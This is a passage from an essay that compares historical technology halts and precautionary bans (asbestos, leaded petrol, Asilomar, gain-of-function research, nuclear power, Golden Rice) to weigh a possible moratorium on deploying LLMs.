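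In *They ban products, don't they?*, a 2024 blog post, Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, answered people who say that nobody has ever banned scientific progress. He argued that LLMs are products, and that societies do ban harmful products, though the evidence takes time to come in. He is right, but governments banned his examples, asbestos and leaded petrol, after scientists had documented the damage and when substitutes existed. These bans don't show that a society will ban a useful product because nobody understands it.

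In a second post, *AI and Asbestos*, Bjarnason rejects weighing harms against benefits. He takes a sentence by somebody who had found three promising uses for AI tools and replaces "AI" with "asbestos". The result sounds absurd only because readers already know that asbestos kills, and the same sentence about penicillin would sound sensible. Bjarnason also weighs harms against benefits in his first post, where his test for a ban is whether a product does "vastly more harm than good".

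His better point is that finding a good use for a technology does not help the people it harms elsewhere. Asbestos had good uses. Theatre fires killed 2,216 people in the 1870s and 1880s, and a writer in 1919 claimed that asbestos could have saved 95% of them. But most of the theatregoers it later protected were not the workers who had breathed the dust.

### Leaded petrol, a halt that ended badly

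Leaded petrol is the closest of these precedents to a deployment moratorium, because its maker stopped selling it while scientists studied it. In the early 1920s engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from "knocking". In October 1924 five workers who had handled the compound at a plant in New Jersey died within days of one another, and others hallucinated. New York City banned the fuel for over three years.

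*Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes the conference on leaded petrol that the US Surgeon General called in May 1925. A doctor who had treated workers wanted the fuel withheld until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. The manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, agreed to stop sales until a committee of leading scientists had reported.

The committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided the government regulated it. It also warned that longer exposure and wider use might be more dangerous, and urged the government to keep investigating. Sales resumed in 1926. The government never paid for the research, and for the next 40 years General Motors and Ethyl funded all the studies.

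By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained lead. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop calling the fuel dangerous. (In 2023 CAIDP asked the same agency to halt ChatGPT's maker.) At its peak in the 1970s, leaded petrol released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in the United States and about the same amount in Europe. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, attributes millions of premature deaths worldwide to leaded petrol and lists lower intelligence among its effects on children.

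Sales were easy to stop because one company made the additive, but the test for resuming them was too weak. The committee looked for signs of poisoning in working adults over a few months, while the worst damage came from small doses over years, especially in children. The doctor had asked for proof that the additive was safe, but the committee asked only whether anybody had proved harm, and after seven months nobody had. A short halt with a weak test can therefore be worse than no halt, because the company can then claim official approval.

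More basic science would not have helped much. Doctors had known since Roman times that lead is poisonous. They didn't know how much people would absorb from street air, which they could have learned by measuring the lead in people's blood in several cities every year. The conference also didn't discuss alternatives, although the same General Motors engineers had praised alcohol as an anti-knock fuel in 1921.

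In 1972, the US Environmental Protection Agency reversed the committee's approach by proposing a health-based limit on lead. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* records that the agency interpreted the law as allowing it to act without irrefutable evidence of harm. Few published studies supported the proposal at the time, and the agency had trouble finding scientists who would defend it in public.

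### Social media

Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, draws on the more recent case of social media. Luca Belli co-founded Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics when social media companies were starting to let outside researchers see their data. The companies later began to restrict that access. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and in 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, closed a tool that outsiders used to track what was spreading on its sites.

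The history of social media weakens the argument that society learns about a technology by using it. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers' mental health, partly because the companies held the best data. Chatbots are even harder to study from outside because a conversation, unlike a public post, is visible only to the user and the company. Researchers have to ask users to donate their chats, and those who agree may not be typical.

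Rather than a halt, Belli wants outside audits that companies can't refuse, as in European food law, where legislators define what "safe" means and officials take their own samples. He worked on the European rules that give researchers access to social media data, so he has a stake in this approach, but the approach fits the history he describes. He also wants stronger privacy law, because people tell chatbots directly what social media companies had to infer.

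### Counting warnings and false alarms

Individual cases can't show how often warnings turn out to be right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects 14 case histories, including asbestos, radiation and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In every case, someone warned early and governments acted too late. The editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, they named the Millennium Bug as a case to examine later.

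For the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the editors took advice on subjects from the agency's scientific committee and an academy devoted to occupational and environmental health, and looked for authors who had already studied each hazard extensively. David Gee, who co-wrote the chapters on asbestos and petrol, had visited asbestos factories as a trade union's safety adviser. Such people know their cases very well, but no one can work out from 14 warnings that came true how many others did not.

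The second volume tries to fill this gap. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, gathered 88 cases that other writers, mostly critics of regulation, had called false alarms. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Their classification comes out as follows:

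| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had ignored part of the risk | 7 |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between". Four of the 88 cases, or 4.5%, were false alarms, but that figure mainly measures how careless the critics were. If we count only the cases that Hansen and Tickner considered settled as real or false, the figure is four out of 32, or one in eight. If all the unresolved cases proved harmless, false alarms would make up 36 of the 88, or 41%. None of these figures gives the share of precautionary rules that are mistaken, which would require a random sample of rules.

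The verdicts are also open to dispute. An earlier version of the count appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that its criteria label many highly uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating cautious upper limits as true values. The 2013 list still classes the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although US regulators generally regard it as safe. Genetically modified organisms are among the list's unresolved cases, but in 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the genetically modified crops on sale were riskier to eat than other crops.

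A rule against a real risk can still be excessive. Hansen and Tickner assess whether the danger existed, but not whether people gained more than they lost from the precaution. Someone deciding whether to halt LLMs needs to know both.

Only one of the four genuine false alarms closely resembles halting a technology. In 1968 US regulators withdrew permission to sterilise canned bacon with radiation, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. They approved no new uses until the 1980s, though a World Health Organization review found the method safe in 1981. Consumers lost fairly little, because better hygiene could achieve much the same result. The most harmful false alarm led the government to do too much. In 1976 it vaccinated 40 million Americans against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and it stopped after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including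 six deaths.

Successful precautions are hard to count because a product kept off the market has no victims. Americans know that their regulator was right to hold back the sedative thalidomide around 1960 only because thousands of children were born with malformed limbs in countries that sold it. For the same reason, researchers would learn more from a halt on LLMs in some countries than from a worldwide one.

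### Two halts on research

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which combines genetic material from different organisms. According to *Trust in Science*, the letter covered two types of experiment. One added genes for bacterial toxins or antibiotic resistance to self-copying DNA. The other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours. Berg and his colleagues feared that altered bacteria would escape and spread disease.

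Everyone complied, and the pause lasted seven months. It ended in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, about 150 scientists met with lawyers and others. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, admit that the scientists had few data to judge by. The scientists at the meeting let the work resume under strict rules, which banned some experiments and required secure laboratories or weakened organisms for others. Governments relaxed the rules as evidence came in. After 20 years and millions of experiments, Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health.

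Both had organised the conference, so they are judging their own work, but few biologists would dispute the record. Asilomar is the best precedent for a short halt that people approved of in hindsight. Work could resume once there was agreement on how to contain the danger, and scientists learned whether the danger was real only after they had resumed.

Compliance was feasible because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, the scientists knew and watched one another, and no product was on sale. Commercial interest was already growing, as Yi (2025) shows in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. One of the inventors helped to found Genentech in 1976, and in the race to produce insulin that followed, a University of California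 team broke the new safety rules. Hurlbut (2025) writes in *Taking responsibility* that people still hold up Asilomar as a model of scientists governing themselves. But in 2008 Berg doubted that such a conference could happen again, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*.

The US government itself imposed the other halt, on some *gain-of-function* research, which alters a virus to find out what would make it more dangerous. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding such work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases. The pause initially covered 21 projects, but officials later exempted ten. A risk assessment of about 1,000 pages could mostly only compare the risks of different experiments, because data on laboratory accidents were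 too scarce to estimate the absolute danger.

The three-year funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government set up a panel to review risky proposals one at a time. People still disagreed about whether the research was worth the risk, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump, whose first administration had lifted the pause, ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous experiments of this kind.

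Unlike these halts, which stopped research, a moratorium on deployment would let scientists keep testing LLMs, which should make it easier to learn something during the halt. Berg's colleagues had to decide with few data partly because they had suspended some of the experiments that could have supplied them.

But people would give up much more under a halt on use. A biologist in 1974 could work on something else for seven months and keep her salary. The AI companies would lose most of their income, and over a billion people would lose a service they had chosen. A government could order a few companies to stop, as with the maker of leaded petrol, but those companies would have a far stronger reason to resist than Berg's colleagues did. The gain-of-function pause worked through government grants, and no government pays for most use of ChatGPT.

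### Nuclear power and Golden Rice

Nuclear power is the standard example of excessive caution. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that it had prevented about 1.84 million deaths since 1971 by replacing fuels that pollute the air, mainly coal. In 2017 the researcher Peter Lang estimated that a faster expansion could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths. A study of Germany's decision to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident attributed about 1,100 deaths a year to the resulting air pollution.

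The German figure is probably the most reliable, since it is based on a comparison of actual power stations over a few years. Lang assumed that the industry could have kept up its early growth and falling costs for decades. Other energy researchers objected that Kharecha and Hansen had compared nuclear power almost entirely with coal, when a country could also have saved energy or built wind farms. This objection is fair for recent years but weak for the 1970s, when wind and solar power were far too expensive.

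It is also unclear how much of the delay was due to caution. Hansen and Tickner point out that US utilities had postponed 122 of 191 nuclear projects by late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. But safety rules and public opposition also raised costs, so critics of caution can reasonably attribute part of the delay to it.

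Physicists understood fission very well, but the risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant was still uncertain. A 1975 US report put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island between one in 250 and one in 25,000 for each year that a reactor runs. The estimate spanned a factor of 100 because accidents also depend on valves, operators and luck.

Golden Rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, and many of them die. The rice's inventors announced it in 2000. The Philippines approved it for farming in 2021, but in 2024 a court there withdrew the permit until officials could prove that the rice was safe.

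The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a decade of delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India. That is about 23,000 deaths if each child who died lost 60 years and none of the loss is attributed to blindness. They used an option-value model like those described earlier to calculate that waiting would make sense only if the feared harm came to at least $199 million a year.

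Their estimate assumes that the rice was ready early in the decade. The version announced in 2000 contained little beta-carotene, and a 2005 version had up to 23 times as much. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in the Philippines, blame much of the delay on plant breeders' difficulty in producing a variety that yielded as well as ordinary rice. Vitamin capsules were also reducing the deficiency. Caution therefore probably led to the loss of fewer than 1.4 million years of life, but the loss is unlikely to be zero.

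### The cases side by side

In the table, "mechanism" means how the harm would come about, as far as people knew when they adopted or halted the technology. The last column compares each case with LLMs.

| Case | Mechanism known? | Harm reversible? | Few actors? | Substitute? | LLMs, and where the sides disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | No | No | No | For most uses, by the 1970s | Supporters of a halt fear equally slow harms. Opponents say a chatbot can be switched off. |
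| Leaded petrol | Yes, but not the dose | Largely not, in children | Yes, one maker | Yes, alcohol | LLMs also have few makers, apart from open weights. The sides disagree on who must prove what. |
| Social media | Partly | Disputed | Yes | Partly | The closest match. The sides disagree on how much damage it did. |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Feared not | Yes | Slower methods | LLMs have far more users and more money at stake. The sides disagree on whether the dangers are as speculative. |
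| Gain-of-function research | Partly | No, if a virus spreads | Yes | Disputed | Similar only if LLMs can help to cause a pandemic, which the sides dispute. |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Only over decades | Yes | Yes, mainly coal | Opponents say people would turn to something worse. Supporters say older software and human experts are safer. |
| Golden Rice | Largely | Disputed, as seeds spread | At first | Partly, capsules | Open weights spread like seeds. The sides disagree on how many people a delay would hurt. |

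Whether people knew the mechanism is a poor guide to whether caution was wise. Governments were right to ban asbestos without knowing how it caused disease, and doctors' knowledge of lead did not keep it out of petrol. The number of actors better explains which halts people obeyed, and the quality of the substitute explains much of how much people lost by halting.

LLM products differ greatly on those two measures. A companion chatbot for teenagers comes from an identifiable company, and its users could see their friends instead, so a halt would be fairly easy to enforce and most of them would lose little. A coding assistant also comes from an identifiable company, but a programmer who lost it would have to work more slowly. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a halt would have to reach everyone who has a copy.
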